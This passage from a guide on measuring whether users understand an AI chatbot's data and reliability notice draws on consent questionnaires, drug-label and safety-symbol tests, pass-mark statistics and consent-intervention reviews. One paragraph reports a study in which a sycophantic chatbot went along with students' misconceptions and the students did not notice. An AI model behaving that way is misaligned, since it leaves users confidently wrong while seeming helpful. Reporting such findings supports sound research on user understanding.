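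People scored worse than chance on this question, so most weren't simply guessing. They may well have assumed that nobody would explain a study to them that they couldn't join. One question is weak evidence by itself, but all 12 questions were true/false, so the format alone can't explain the drop.

Scenarios take longer to write than plain questions, though software can still mark them if the answers are fixed. A long scenario tests reading as much as understanding of the system. People may also answer what ought to happen instead of what will, and "No, that would be wrong" and "No, the company can't do that" both appear in the data as "no." Asking for a short reason shows which one they meant.

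Users can also be asked to predict what the system will do. The advantage in software is that they can often check their answer immediately. Dev predicts that the switch is off, opens the settings and finds it on. The surprise may teach him more than a message saying he is wrong, although that is a guess and not a research finding. Malki and colleagues also asked for a prediction in their question about opting out of training.

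Dev can see the switch, but he can't watch the company train a model, so the correct answer about training itself has to come from the policy. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently the next time, so asking users "If ten people typed this, would all ten get the same answer?" is safer than asking them to predict its reply.

### Show-back, and combining the formats

In show-back, Dev has to find a switch. This format identifies people who can explain the rule but can't act on it. A clinician has to watch the patient, whereas the chatbot's builders need a mock-up of the settings screen. The software can then check whether the switch moved.

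Show-back may not reveal whether a user knew the fact being tested, since someone told to turn training off can follow the labels without having known it was on. It also works better for training, deletion and connected accounts, which have controls that people can operate, than for the fact that an answer can sound certain and be wrong. The nearest equivalent for that fact is to give the user an answer with a link and ask them to show how they would check it. Most of the Copilot users whom Seymour and colleagues watched would have had trouble with this task.

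Few builders can test every fact in every format. In *Training trial staff in the use of a mixed method assessment*, Mbogua, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2012) describe a tool that HIV vaccine researchers settled on, with true/false questions for the simpler ideas and open scenarios for the complex ones. For an AI product, it makes sense to vary the format by stage as well as by difficulty. While drafting the notice, the builders can ask 20 or 30 people to explain each critical fact and operate each control. Everyone else can then answer short multiple-choice scenarios in a few minutes.

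### The established consent questionnaires

Builders don't have to start from nothing, because medical researchers have been writing consent questionnaires for decades. Gillies, Duthie and colleagues (2018), in *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials*, found 14 with published evidence on how well they measure, containing 179 questions between them. Three come up often:

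| Instrument | What it measures | Format and time | Main evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of Informed Consent (QuIC) | Knowledge of a trial (20 questions) and felt understanding (14 ratings) | The patient fills it in; about 7 minutes | Experts checked its content against US regulations; repeat tests agreed moderately |
| University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC) | Understanding and appreciation | An interviewer asks 10 questions and scores each from 0 to 2; under 5 minutes | Tests on 127 outpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 30 healthy people |
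| MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) | Understanding, appreciation, reasoning and the ability to express a choice | A trained interviewer asks 21 open questions, scored from 0 to 2; 15 to 20 minutes | Different markers gave similar scores |

The QuIC is the closest to a comprehension check for ordinary users, and it is the most used tool in Faisal and colleagues' review. They rate the evidence for it as low in their comparison of tools but moderate in their conclusion. Its agreement on repeat testing was between 0.66 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0.70 is the usual minimum. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* reports that earlier reviews praised its development and coverage. The low rating and the praise can both be right, since a questionnaire may ask about the right things without anyone having shown that it measures them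 consistently.

Faisal and colleagues gave their top rating to three other tools. In two of them, an observer scores the consent conversation and the participant answers no questions. In the third, the Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire from The Gambia, interviewers read questions aloud in the participant's own language, and the participant can answer by speaking or by pointing to a symbol. The questionnaire's agreement on repeat testing was 0.94. An AI company whose users read poorly could learn more from this design than from the QuIC.

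The UBACC and the MacCAT-CR were instead built to help researchers judge whether a person is able to make the decision at all, for example when the person has dementia or a severe mental illness. *A new brief instrument for assessing decisional capacity for clinical research* (2007) introduced the UBACC as a screen to find people who need a fuller assessment or more explanation. In the protocol for a trial in Botswana, *A culturally adapted brief intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder*, the investigators write out answers to the UBACC that earn 0, 1 or 2 points before recruiting anyone, and staff may rephrase a question if the person seems lost.

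Such a tool is hard to validate because there is no perfect measure of capacity to compare it with, so researchers usually use expert opinion instead. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* compared the scores of 37 people with Alzheimer's disease and 15 older people without it against the judgments of three experts. A chatbot's builders could similarly interview 30 people who have taken the quiz and check whether those who passed can explain the facts.

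None of these questionnaires can simply be moved to an AI product, since their questions are about trials and any rewritten version would need fresh testing. The MacCAT-CR's four-part structure is still worth borrowing. For the training fact, it might become:

- Understanding: "What may the company do with your chats?"
- Appreciation: "Do you think that includes what you typed this morning?"
- Reasoning: "What makes that setting seem better to you than the other one?"
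- Choice: "Do you want training on or off?"

An ordinary quiz leaves out the appreciation question. The reasoning question has no required conclusion, so a user who knows that the company trains on his chats and is happy with that can get full marks.

### Self-ratings and tests of AI literacy

Questionnaires on AI literacy (knowing what AI systems do and how to use them sensibly) either ask people to rate themselves on statements such as "I can tell when an AI's answer is wrong" or ask questions with right answers. Only the second kind tests understanding, and research on consent gives good reason not to use self-ratings as a substitute.

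The QuIC includes both a knowledge test and a self-rating of understanding. Among 207 cancer patients in Boston who had recently joined trials, the two had a correlation of 0.25, so a patient's own rating was a very weak predictor of their test score. In MacQueen and colleagues' Tanzanian study, the two groups rated the information as about equally easy, although one had just shown 83% comprehension and the other 61%. Ma and colleagues' privacy-policy experiment also found a gap between felt and tested understanding.

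Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) report something similar with chatbots in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty models. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot, which went along with their mistaken ideas, and another that corrected them. The students judged true/false statements before and after each task. They corrected fewer of their misconceptions with the sycophantic chatbot, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

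The sample was small, and the quiz covered machine learning, not the chatbots. The result is still evidence against asking users whether an assistant has taught them anything, or whether they would notice if it misled them.

Even a good objective test of AI literacy can't replace questions about the product. ChatGPT's memory feature stumped the AI researcher among Zhang and colleagues' interviewees, and Dev might know how engineers train a language model and still be wrong about the default setting on his own account. A general test is more useful for describing a sample. If the people who tried out the notice scored far above typical users on it, their results will make the notice look clearer than typical users would find it.

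### Recording how sure people are

A wrong answer can come from someone who doesn't know the answer or from someone who is certain of something false. These cases need different treatment because a user who knows he doesn't know may look up the setting before pasting in something private, while a user like Dev has no reason to look.

An ordinary score can hide whether people are unsure or mistaken, as answers from the Boston patients show. On the QuIC, they could agree, disagree or say they were unsure about the false statement that all the treatments in their trial were standard for their type of cancer. Of 29 patients randomly assigned to the new treatment, 10 disagreed, 9 were unsure and 10 agreed. Of 29 assigned to the standard treatment, 10 disagreed, 1 was unsure and 18 agreed. Both groups had 10 right answers, but nearly all the other patients in the second group agreed with the false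 statement, while about half of those in the first were unsure.

The researchers thought that many of these patients had answered about their own treatment, which was standard, instead of about the whole trial. A badly worded question sometimes causes a cluster of confident wrong answers. Builders would want to know about such a cluster whether the fault is in the question or in users' understanding, and they could not see it in the percentage of correct answers.

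The simplest version for a chatbot is to follow each question with "How sure are you?" and the options "guessing", "fairly sure" and "certain". Suppose 45 of 100 testers get the question about training on their chats wrong. If 40 of them were guessing, the notice probably failed to get the fact across, and the builders could move it higher or make it shorter. If 35 were certain, the notice has to contradict what they believe: "We train on your chats even if you never agreed to this separately." A correct guess should not count as understanding if getting the fact wrong could put someone in hospital.

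Some quizzes go further and give points for well-judged confidence. The scoring rule has to be chosen carefully, or it rewards bluffing. Say a tester states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the distance from the truth: 1 − *c* if the answer is right and *c* if it is wrong. A tester who really has a 60% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.48 for honestly saying 60%, but only 0.40 for claiming to be certain. Squaring the penalties removes the incentive. If *p* is the real chance of being right, the expected penalty becomes

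*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²

which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. The same tester now expects 0.24 for honesty and 0.40 for bluffing.

Few people trying out a chatbot will care about their penalty score, so the three labels are usually enough. The labels are still self-report, though, and some people are certain about everything. They are useful for sorting wrong answers when deciding how to rewrite a notice, but confidence is a poor reason to let someone through.

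## Writing the questions, setting the pass mark and testing on a sample

Suppose the builders of the invented chatbot drop the lowest-scoring of their seven facts, the one about memory, and write a multiple-choice scenario for each of the other six. They will use these questions to find out before release whether the notice works, and perhaps later to decide whether a particular user has understood it, so a badly written question would make both results unreliable.

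### One fact and four believable answers

The top fact on the list is that a linked source may not support the answer. A first draft of the question might read, "The chatbot says a home insulation grant closes on 30 June, and it links to a web page. What does the link prove?"

- The government supplied the date.
- The company has checked the date.
- The page gives the same date.
- Nothing for certain, as the page may say something different, so you should open it first.

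Anyone used to quizzes will pick the last option without knowing anything about chatbots, because it is by far the longest and the only cautious one. NBME, the organization behind US doctors' licensing exams, warns in *Constructing Written Test Questions For the Basic and Clinical Sciences* (2020) against long options, vague terms, negative wording, grammar that fits only one option, and absolute words such as "always". A second draft removes the clues with the question "Ana has not opened the link. Which of these does she know?"

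- The page gives 30 June as the closing date.
- The page is about the grant.
- The company has checked the date.
- The chatbot put a link under its answer.

The first two wrong options come from the Copilot users whom Seymour and colleagues watched, most of whom took links as proof without opening them. The third is the builders' guess. If nobody picks it in early testing, they should replace it with a mistake testers made when answering in their own words. *Crowdsourcing Participatory Evaluation of Medical Pictograms Using Amazon Mechanical Turk* reports that less plausible wrong options can inflate scores on a multiple-choice symbol test by 30%.

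Four other common faults are easy to fix once someone has noticed them:

| Draft question | Fault | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff read your chats, and do they disappear when you delete them? | It tests two facts, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one the user got wrong | Two separate questions |
| Chatbots can sound sure and be wrong. What does it mean if an answer has no warning? | The first sentence gives away the fact | The chatbot gives Ana a dose with no warning. What does the missing warning tell her? |
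| Which of these is not gone after you delete a chat? | The double negative trips up people who know the fact | Ana deletes a chat. What can the company still have? |
| May the company train on your chats unless you turn this off? | A user can match the words to the notice | Ana changes no settings and pastes in a chapter of her novel. May the company train on it? |

A subtler clue is an option such as "talk to a doctor", which people who don't know the answer may choose because it seems the right thing to do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore recommends that companies testing the labels of nonprescription medicines avoid multiple choice when that is the correct answer (*Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products*, 2010). Sherwood's *User test* also advises against such questions in tests of medicine leaflets, which Sherwood assesses for Sweden's regulator.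 For a chatbot, the equivalent option is "check with a professional". Marta would have chosen it and then acted on the answer about ibuprofen anyway. The builders would learn more by showing her the answer and asking, "What would you do next, and why?"

FDA generally recommends using multiple choice sparingly, because answers people produce themselves are more reliable evidence of comprehension. It also recommends including "I don't know" as an option so that people needn't guess. This works well when nothing depends on the answer, but if people must pass the test to get access, choosing "I don't know" could keep them out, so most will guess.

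### A trial run with people thinking aloud

A question that looks clear can still have faults its writers can't see. In the method for leaflets that Sherwood describes, two or three people try the questions before the main test. For the chatbot, each of them would read a question aloud, say what they think it means, and talk through the options before choosing. The interviewer would take notes and not correct anything until the end.

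Suppose a tester picks the right answer about Ana's link and explains, "It felt like a trick, and that's the only one that has to be true." When the interviewer asks what she would expect to find on the page, she says, "The closing date." She chose the right answer by logic but still believes that a link confirms an answer. A third draft might ask how Ana could find out whether the date is right, with the options "ask the chatbot if it's sure", "see whether the answer has a link", "find the date on the linked page" and "ask the same question again". This is closer to what a user has to do, although a careful reader might still work out the right answer from the options.

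The opposite problem is a wrong answer given for a good reason. A tester might say that the company can't train on Ana's novel because her account is a work account, and work accounts do have different rules on some products. The writer should then add to the question that her account is personal. Neither problem would show up in the scores, since the first tester was marked right and the second wrong, like everyone else who chose those options.

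### What guessing does to a pass mark

Say the pass mark is five out of six, the lowest score that clears the 80% that Ma and colleagues required in their privacy-policy experiment. If a person has a chance *p* of getting each question right, the chance of exactly *k* right answers out of *n* is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* questions they get right. Someone who guesses every answer from four options has *p* = 1/4, so their chance of getting at least five is 6 × (1/4)⁵ × 3/4 + (1/4)⁶, or about 0.5%.

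But most people know something. Someone who knows three of the answers needs to guess only two of the remaining three to pass, and the chance of guessing at least two is 3 × (1/4)² × 3/4 + (1/4)³ = 10/64, or about 16%. If this person can retake the test once with new questions and learns nothing in between, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − (54/64)², or about 29%.

These figures assume that all four options are believable. If one is obviously wrong, guessers choose among three, and if two are, they have the same odds as on a true/false question.

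| Who takes the check | Four believable options | Three believable options | True/false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses all six | 0.5% | 2% | 11% |
| Knows three, guesses three | 16% | 26% | 50% |
| Knows three, guesses three, has two attempts | 29% | 45% | 75% |

A user like Dev, who is sure of something false, does worse than a guesser if one of the wrong options matches his belief, because he will choose it every time. Someone who knows three facts, is firmly wrong about a fourth and guesses the other two has to guess both correctly to pass, and the chance of that is 1 in 16.

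The check also fails people it should pass. Someone who gets each question right nine times out of ten, perhaps because they occasionally misread one, still scores below five about 11% of the time. We can compare possible rules using a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, of whom 700 are careful people like this and 300 know half the answers and guess the rest.

| Rule | Careful users who fail (of 700) | Half-informed users who pass (of 300) |
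|---|---|---|
| Five of six, one attempt | 80 | 47 |
| Five of six, two attempts with new questions | 9 | 86 |
| Six of six, one attempt | 328 | 5 |
| Ten of twelve, one attempt | 78 | 11 |

Requiring a perfect score is too strict, since it fails almost half of the careful users to keep out 42 more of the half-informed. Allowing a second attempt lets in nearly all the careful users, but also almost twice as many who don't know enough. Doubling the number of questions to twelve works best in theory, but many people who want to use a chatbot would leave rather than answer them all.

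A retake is a much weaker test if it repeats the same questions. Suppose the software tells people which answers were wrong and lets them try those questions again. The person who knows three facts can then rule out one option on each question they missed, which raises their chance of passing within two attempts from 29% to 50%. If the software shows the right answers, anyone who remembers them will pass the second time. A retake should therefore use a new scenario about the same fact, after a different explanation.

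### Facts that a total score can hide

A pass mark of five out of six lets users get any one fact wrong. Marta could know who reads her chats, what happens when she deletes one and how to stop the company training on them, yet still believe that the chatbot would tell her if it didn't know something. If that were her only mistake, she would pass with 83%, but it could put her father in hospital.

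To prevent this, the builders can ask of each fact on the list whether they would be content for someone to use the system with only that fact wrong. If not, the question becomes a required item, which the user has to get right whatever their total score. On the worked list, the fact that an answer can sound certain and be wrong would clearly qualify, though the fact about training probably would not.

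Each required item makes more careful users fail. With a pass mark of five, a person who is right nine times out of ten fails 11% of the time if no item is required, 17% if one is, and 23% if two are. So the builders should require very few. When a user misses a required item, it also makes sense to explain the fact again and ask a different question about it. A careful user will then get the fact right on one of the two tries 99% of the time. But a guesser has a 44% chance, which is far too high for a fact about medicine doses. For one or two facts of that kind, the builders could ask for an answer in the user's own words, which is much harder to guess.

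If the builders have chosen the required items well, the total score adds little to a decision about one user. A pass mark of five out of six is arbitrary, and anyone who sets it should be able to say which wrong answer they would accept.

### How regulators decide that a text is clear enough

Before release, the builders need to know whether the notice works for users as a group. Regulators and standards bodies face the same problem with medicine leaflets, drug labels and warning symbols. The comparison below uses the *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* (2019) for leaflets, which the UK medicines regulator, MHRA, wrote under EU law. It uses FDA's 2010 advice for US drug labels. It uses two standards for symbols, the US standard *Criteria for Safety Symbols* (ANSI, 2011) and the international standard *Graphical symbols* (ISO, 2014).

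| | Medicine leaflets (EU law) | Nonprescription drug labels (US) | Safety symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | For every question, 90% find the information and 90% of those understand it | The company sets a target for each main message in advance, and the low end of the 95% range must clear it | 85% correct in the US; 67% is the usual international figure |
| Sample | At least two rounds of 10 people | No fixed number, but large enough to judge people with low literacy separately | 50 under ANSI, with an adjusted scoring table for smaller groups |
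| People who read poorly | The threshold refers to literate adults | In proportion to their share of the US population, and identified by a reading test | Under ISO, an assistant may read the instructions aloud and write down the answers |

In a leaflet test, an interviewer hands each participant an exact copy of the leaflet and asks about 15 questions aloud. The participant finds the information and says what they would do. They keep the leaflet throughout because the test measures whether they can use it, not memorize it. For example, MHRA approves of asking what people would do if they noticed unusual aches in their legs after starting the tablets, but rejects "Who makes this medicine?" and "Please list four side-effects." If the results fall short, the company revises the leaflet and tests it on new people.

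The two 90% figures multiply to 81%, as Sherwood explains, and regulators round this to 16 people out of 20. HALMED's *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* apply the same rule in Croatia. MHRA requires each question to pass by itself, so that good scores on easy questions can't make up for a warning that people miss. It also counts an answer as a failure if the participant had difficulty finding it.

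A different 16 people can succeed on each question, however. If 80% of users knew each of the six facts about the chatbot, and knowing one fact didn't affect the chance of knowing another, only about 26% would know all six. In practice, users who know one fact tend to know others, so the true share would be higher, but a notice can still pass every question while many users have something wrong. This is another reason to decide which facts every user must know.

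### What 20 or 100 testers can show

Twenty people can't measure understanding precisely. Suppose 18 of 20 testers answer a question correctly. The share of all users who would do so might be 90%, but it might easily be lower or higher. The usual way to express the doubt is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. One good formula for small samples is the Wilson interval:

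(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of testers who were right, *n* is the number of testers and *z* is 1.96.

| Right answers | Share of testers | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

So a leaflet can meet the European standard even when only three in five readers understand one of its warnings. The standard is still useful, because small rounds of testing are good at finding common faults. If 30% of users misread a sentence, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten testers will too. But if 5% of users misread it, which would be 50,000 people for a chatbot with a million users, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 testers will.

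To claim that at least 80% of users understand a fact, the builders need the low end of the range to be above 80%. With 20 testers, they need a perfect score, because 19 right answers give a low end of 76%. With 100 testers, 88 right answers are enough. If the testers are the wrong people, such as the builders' colleagues, a larger sample will only make the wrong figure more precise.

### The naloxone label

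In 2018, FDA tested its own label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses and was then available to Americans only on prescription. Manufacturers said that having to run consumer studies was a barrier to selling it over the counter, so the agency designed a model label and paid for a study of it. FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* reports the results for 710 people, including opioid users, their friends and families, and teenagers.

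Each participant read the label and then talked through what they would do if a friend had overdosed, while an interviewer ticked off the steps. The interviewer then described situations involving other people, asked what those people should do, and followed each answer with "Why do you say that?" Cohen, an FDA official, told RAPS, an association for people who work in drug regulation, that the method of ticking off steps could also be used for other labels that set out a process. It would suit show-back tasks on a chatbot, such as disconnecting an email account.

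FDA set a target for each of eight main messages before the study. The low end of the confidence interval for the share of participants who answered acceptably had to reach 90% for calling 911 immediately, 85% for the other emergency steps, and 80% for what the drug is for and the signs of an overdose. Six messages met their targets. On calling 911, 641 participants (90.3%) answered acceptably, but the low end of the interval was 87.9%, below the target. About 655 acceptable answers would have been enough. The combined score for the first three steps also missed its target. Although 95.8% of participants answered acceptably on checking the person, 98.2% on giving a dose and 90.3% on calling 911, only 81.1% described the whole sequence acceptably.

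Of the 69 wrong answers on 911, 44 came from people who had understood part of the message. They would have called, but only after waiting to see what the dose did. The other 25 did not mention calling. From the score alone, FDA would have concluded that the instruction should be more prominent, but the answers suggest that the word "immediately" needed the most work.

On this question, 81.4% of the 237 people with low literacy answered acceptably, against 94.7% of the rest. FDA had deliberately recruited about a third of the sample from the low-literacy group. If only a tenth of the participants had had low literacy, with the same scores in each group, the overall result would have been about 93% and the message would have passed, even though the label was no clearer. The builders of an AI product can hide the same kind of weakness by accident if they recruit from an online panel, which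 probably has few members who find reading hard.

Among the adults who scored as having low literacy, 72% had at least finished high school, so asking about schooling would not have found them. FDA recommends a short reading test instead, such as the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine. FDA also allows an interviewer to ask the questions aloud, so that someone who understands the label doesn't fail because they can't read the question.

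The marking scheme affected the results as much as the sample did. FDA marked answers as correct, acceptable or incorrect, and counted the first two as successes. On the question about what the drug is for, 96.5% of participants succeeded, but only 60.1% gave a strictly correct answer. The higher figure may well be fairer, because a rescuer doesn't need to define an opioid. But anyone who reads that "96% understood" needs to know which answers counted. FDA wrote its marking rules in advance, and its reviewers rechecked a random tenth of the participants' answers. They also found that the contractor had wrongly accepted "call 911" as an answer to the question about repeat doses, though this changed the result for only three people.

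FDA decided that the label was good enough despite the two misses. Its reviewers argued that the 911 result was close to the target, that the marking had been strict, and that 22 of the 69 people who got the step wrong had mentioned calling 911 later in the interview. They also asked manufacturers to look for better wording. The decision was reasonable, since tens of thousands of people were dying of overdoses each year and a delayed call is less dangerous than having no naloxone. Still, the agency had written the label and wanted the drug on sale, and it accepted a miss on its own most important target. Chatbot builders who want to make a similar exception should publish the original target and the result, as FDA did, so that readers can tell a reasoned exception from a target that was changed to fit the result.

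FDA also says that a comprehension study does not predict what people will do. According to FDA slides on a later application to sell naloxone over the counter, the manufacturer supplied a separate study in which people used the device in a simulated emergency.

### Counting the dangerous wrong answers

AI companies could usefully copy a rule from tests of safety symbols. People who may not read English have to understand a symbol on a machine, so testers show someone the symbol and ask what it means and what they should do. According to the *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), the draft ANSI standard requires at least 85% correct answers and at most 5% critical confusions. A critical confusion is a wrong answer that could lead someone into danger, such as taking "do not touch" to mean "press here".

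The two limits separate people who don't know from people who would do the wrong thing. Suppose 88 of 100 testers know that a linked source may not support the answer. If the other 12 say "I don't know", they will probably be careful. If all 12 say that a link means someone has checked the answer, then 12% of users would act on a false belief, and the notice should fail despite its good main score. Showing that a dangerous answer is rare takes more testers than most builders would expect. Even if nobody gives that answer, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval stays above 5% until the builders have tested 73 people.

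The protocol's instructions to participants also help with marking. For a symbol of a hand near some gears, the sample poor answer is "gears and hand" for the meaning and "be careful" for the action. The good answer explains that moving gears could injure you and that you should keep your hand away. The chatbot equivalent of "be careful" is "AI can make mistakes". A marker could easily give credit for that answer because it is true, but it doesn't show that the person would check anything.

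The choice of threshold can greatly change how many items pass. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* applies the two common thresholds to the same 22 signs. Thirteen signs reached the international 67%, but only five exceeded the American 85%. The source of the 67% figure is also unclear. *Pharmaceutical indication pictograms for low literacy viewers* attributes it to the 2014 ISO test method, but in that document ISO leaves the score to whichever organization is adopting the symbol. Neither threshold comes with a reason why that share of people is enough. FDA's approach is easier to defend because the target depends on how much harm a misunderstanding can do.

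The fiberboard workers chose from a list of meanings, which probably made the signs seem clearer than they were. The 1998 revision of the ANSI standard discouraged multiple choice as usually less accurate than open questions, and according to In Compliance Magazine's *ANSI Z535.3*, the 2022 revision removed it.

A cheaper method is to ask people what share of the public would understand a symbol. *Exploring the Use of Pictograms in Privacy Agreements* used it for icons in privacy agreements. Icons with estimates below 47% failed, those above 87% passed, and those in between needed a comprehension test. This is a reasonable way to discard bad icons early, but it relies on people's opinions about what others understand, so it is poor evidence that a notice works.

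### A test plan for the chatbot's notice

The builders can combine these methods. After the trial run of the questions, they show the notice to ten people and ask them an open question about each fact while they can still see the notice. They rewrite the parts that people got wrong and repeat with ten new people until nobody in a round seriously misunderstands the notice. If users will see the notice only once, the builders also need a separate test that asks about the facts again after the notice is gone.

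The builders then finalize the wording, questions, marking rules and targets, and run a larger test to get a figure they can quote. They might set a target of 80% for most facts and 90% for the one that could put someone in hospital if misunderstood. If 90% of users truly understand a fact, a test of about 110 people has an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 80%, and a test of about 140 people has a 90% chance. Showing that a true rate of 95% is above 90% takes roughly 240 to 300 people for the same chances. To make the same claim about people with low literacy, the builders need to test just as many of them.

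The builders should also be prepared for the notice to miss at least one target. If it has a 90% chance of meeting the target on each of six facts, its chance of meeting all six could be as low as 53%. They can recruit more people to improve those odds, or follow the FDA, which recommends setting targets only for messages with serious consequences and treating the rest as secondary.

The result applies only to the version people saw. MHRA warns that even minor changes to the wording or layout of a leaflet can make it harder to read. If a designer later moves the sentence about staff reading chats behind a "learn more" link, the earlier score for that fact no longer applies to the product.

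## How much better explanations raised understanding in health care

If the chatbot's notice misses its target, the builders can rewrite it, add a video, or ask users questions and explain again whatever they got wrong. Medical researchers have tested more than a hundred changes of this kind to informed consent. The most striking figure from that work greatly overstates how much rewriting helps.

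Nishimura and colleagues collected randomized trials on consent to medical research up to September 2010. The trials tested 54 changes to the consent process, and the reviewers could combine the results for 22 of them in a meta-analysis, which averages several trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Compared with the comparison groups, understanding scores were 1.73 standard deviations higher with rewritten or redesigned consent forms, 0.53 higher with longer conversations, and 0.30 higher with videos and computer presentations. The 95% range for videos and computer presentations was −0.23 to 0.84, so they may have made no difference.

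### Turning effect sizes into points on a test

An SMD is easier to judge as points on a test:

gain in points = SMD × standard deviation of the scores

Scores on consent tests seem to have a standard deviation of about 18 points out of 100. It was 18.5 in Tănase and colleagues' Romanian study, and the results of a large trial in US veterans' hospitals, described below, imply about 18. The third column of the table uses this standard deviation to convert the pooled SMDs into points. The last column instead gives the median (middle) gain, based on the average scores that Nishimura and colleagues list for each trial.

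| Change to the consent process | Pooled SMD | Gain this implies, out of 100 | Median gain in the trials' own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten or redesigned form | 1.73 | 31 points | 3 points (21 comparisons) |
| Longer conversation | 0.53 | 10 points | 10.5 points (6 comparisons) |
| Video or computer presentation | 0.30 | 5 points | 4 points (15 comparisons) |
| Quiz with feedback | Not pooled | Not pooled | 11 points (3 comparisons) |

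Rewriting ranks far ahead by SMD but last by the scores themselves, which are more believable. A typical comparison group in the trials of rewritten forms scored 69%, so a gain of 31 points would mean that everyone who read the new form got full marks. The largest gain was 22 points, among 44 hospital employees in 1969, and 14 of the 21 comparisons showed a gain of five points or fewer. In two of them, people did worse with the new version, which had changed only the typeface. One of the few large gains, from 30% to 47% among recent mothers, came from asking them to opt out of a study instead of opting in.

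Some of the exaggeration comes from which trials went into the average. Only 11 of the trials of rewritten forms published numbers that the reviewers could pool, and most of those left out had found no significant gain. In eight of the 11, people only imagined joining a study, and the combined SMD for these trials was 2.23. For the other three, which involved an actual study, it was 0.57, or about 10 points, and the range around that figure included zero.

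Even so, 1.73 looks too high. A trial's size and P value (the chance of a gap at least that large if the change made no difference) roughly determine its SMD. With two equal groups, the SMD is about 2*t*/√*N*, where *N* is the total number of people and *t* is about 2 when the P value is 0.05. One trial of a simplified form had 100 healthy volunteers, average scores of 78% and 82%, and a P value of at most 0.05. If the P value was close to that limit, the SMD was about 0.4. For the average to reach 1.73, other trials would need results many times larger. Entering standard errors (the uncertainty in a group's average) in place of standard deviations (the spread of people's scores) can produce such numbers. With 50 people in each group, that mistake would multiply the SMD by about seven. This is only a guess about what happened here, but 1.73 is too doubtful to use for predicting what a rewrite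 will do.

Nishimura and colleagues give the effect of longer conversations as 0.53 in their summary but 1.03 in their results, which correspond to gains of 10 and 19 points. The trials' scores fit the lower figure better. The best evidence that longer conversations help is a trial with 230 cancer patients, in which those who also got a phone call from an oncology nurse averaged 83%, against 66% for the rest. But in Vellore, India, parents of malnourished children scored 73% whether they discussed a study in a group or one to one.

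When researchers explained more, enrollment held steady or rose in all but one of the medical trials that tracked it. It fell in a 1986 trial in which doctors followed a procedure for disclosing everything to cancer patients, though those patients understood more (74% against 62%). This is only limited reassurance for companies that worry explaining more will drive users away, because patients who have come to see a doctor can't leave as easily as someone trying out a chatbot.

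### Counting the trials that worked

A later review of consent to medical and surgical procedures included 52 controlled trials from 2008 to 2018, which tested 60 changes to the consent process. The trials differed too much to average their results, so the reviewers counted how many changes led to a statistically significant gain in understanding, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Nishimura and colleagues made the same kind of count.

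| Kind of help | Consent to research, trials up to 2010 | Consent to procedures, trials from 2008 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten or extra written material | 9 of 22 (41%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Video and other audiovisual material | 5 of 16 (31%), including computer presentations | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Interactive computer, tablet and phone programs | Counted with video | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Longer conversation | 3 of 6 (50%) | Not counted separately |
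| Quiz with feedback, or teach-back | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Several kinds together, or miscellaneous | 2 of 7 (29%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

The 100% for teach-back and testing is three trials out of three, and the 33% beside it is one out of three. The Wilson formula, used earlier for small groups of testers, gives plausible ranges of 44% to 100% and 6% to 79%, so the underlying success rate could be the same in both reviews. The 85% for interactive programs is based on more trials, 13, and has a range of 58% to 96%. These programs are also the closest to what a chatbot's builders could make.

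Counting successes also means classing a small trial's promising result as a failure. Two of the three quiz trials in the research count involved people with mental illness, who heard questions and answers while staff went through the form. Their average scores were 10 and 11 points higher than the comparison groups' scores, but the trials had only 32 and 24 people, so neither gain was statistically significant. The simplified form counts as a success, although its gain was smaller, from 78% to 82%.

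An explanation that improves understanding may still leave people poorly informed. In a Canadian trial of 100 people having nose surgery, those who got a pamphlet about the risks later remembered an average of 2.3 of five risks, compared with 1.3 for those who didn't. The gain was significant, but the pamphlet's readers had still forgotten more than half of the risks. An AI builder who has set a pass mark for users' understanding needs to know the score people reached as well as the gain.

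One US trial with 100 cataract patients compared information sheets at two reading levels. Patients who had only the usual conversation with a trainee doctor averaged 64% for understanding. The average was 90% with a second-grade sheet and 88% with a 13-minute video, but only 76% with an eighth-grade sheet, a gain that chance could explain. The reviewers rated the trial at high risk of bias, and each group had only about 25 people. Still, the comparison is useful for anyone drafting a notice, because eighth grade is a common target for "plain language" and, by Emanuel and colleagues' figures, is too hard for most US adults.

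The reviews contain little about people who find reading difficult. Only four of the 52 trials on procedures checked whether the effect depended on health literacy. Tamariz, Palacio and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Informed Consent Process for Research Subjects with Low Literacy*, found only six studies, one of them randomized. Comprehension was highest in the two studies that used teach-back or a similar method, and lowest in the two that made the form easier to read. Because the studies gave different tests to different people, this ranking is weak evidence for preferring teach-back, though it gives more reason to doubt that shorter words alone will be enough for users who read poorly.

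### What newer work on teach-back found

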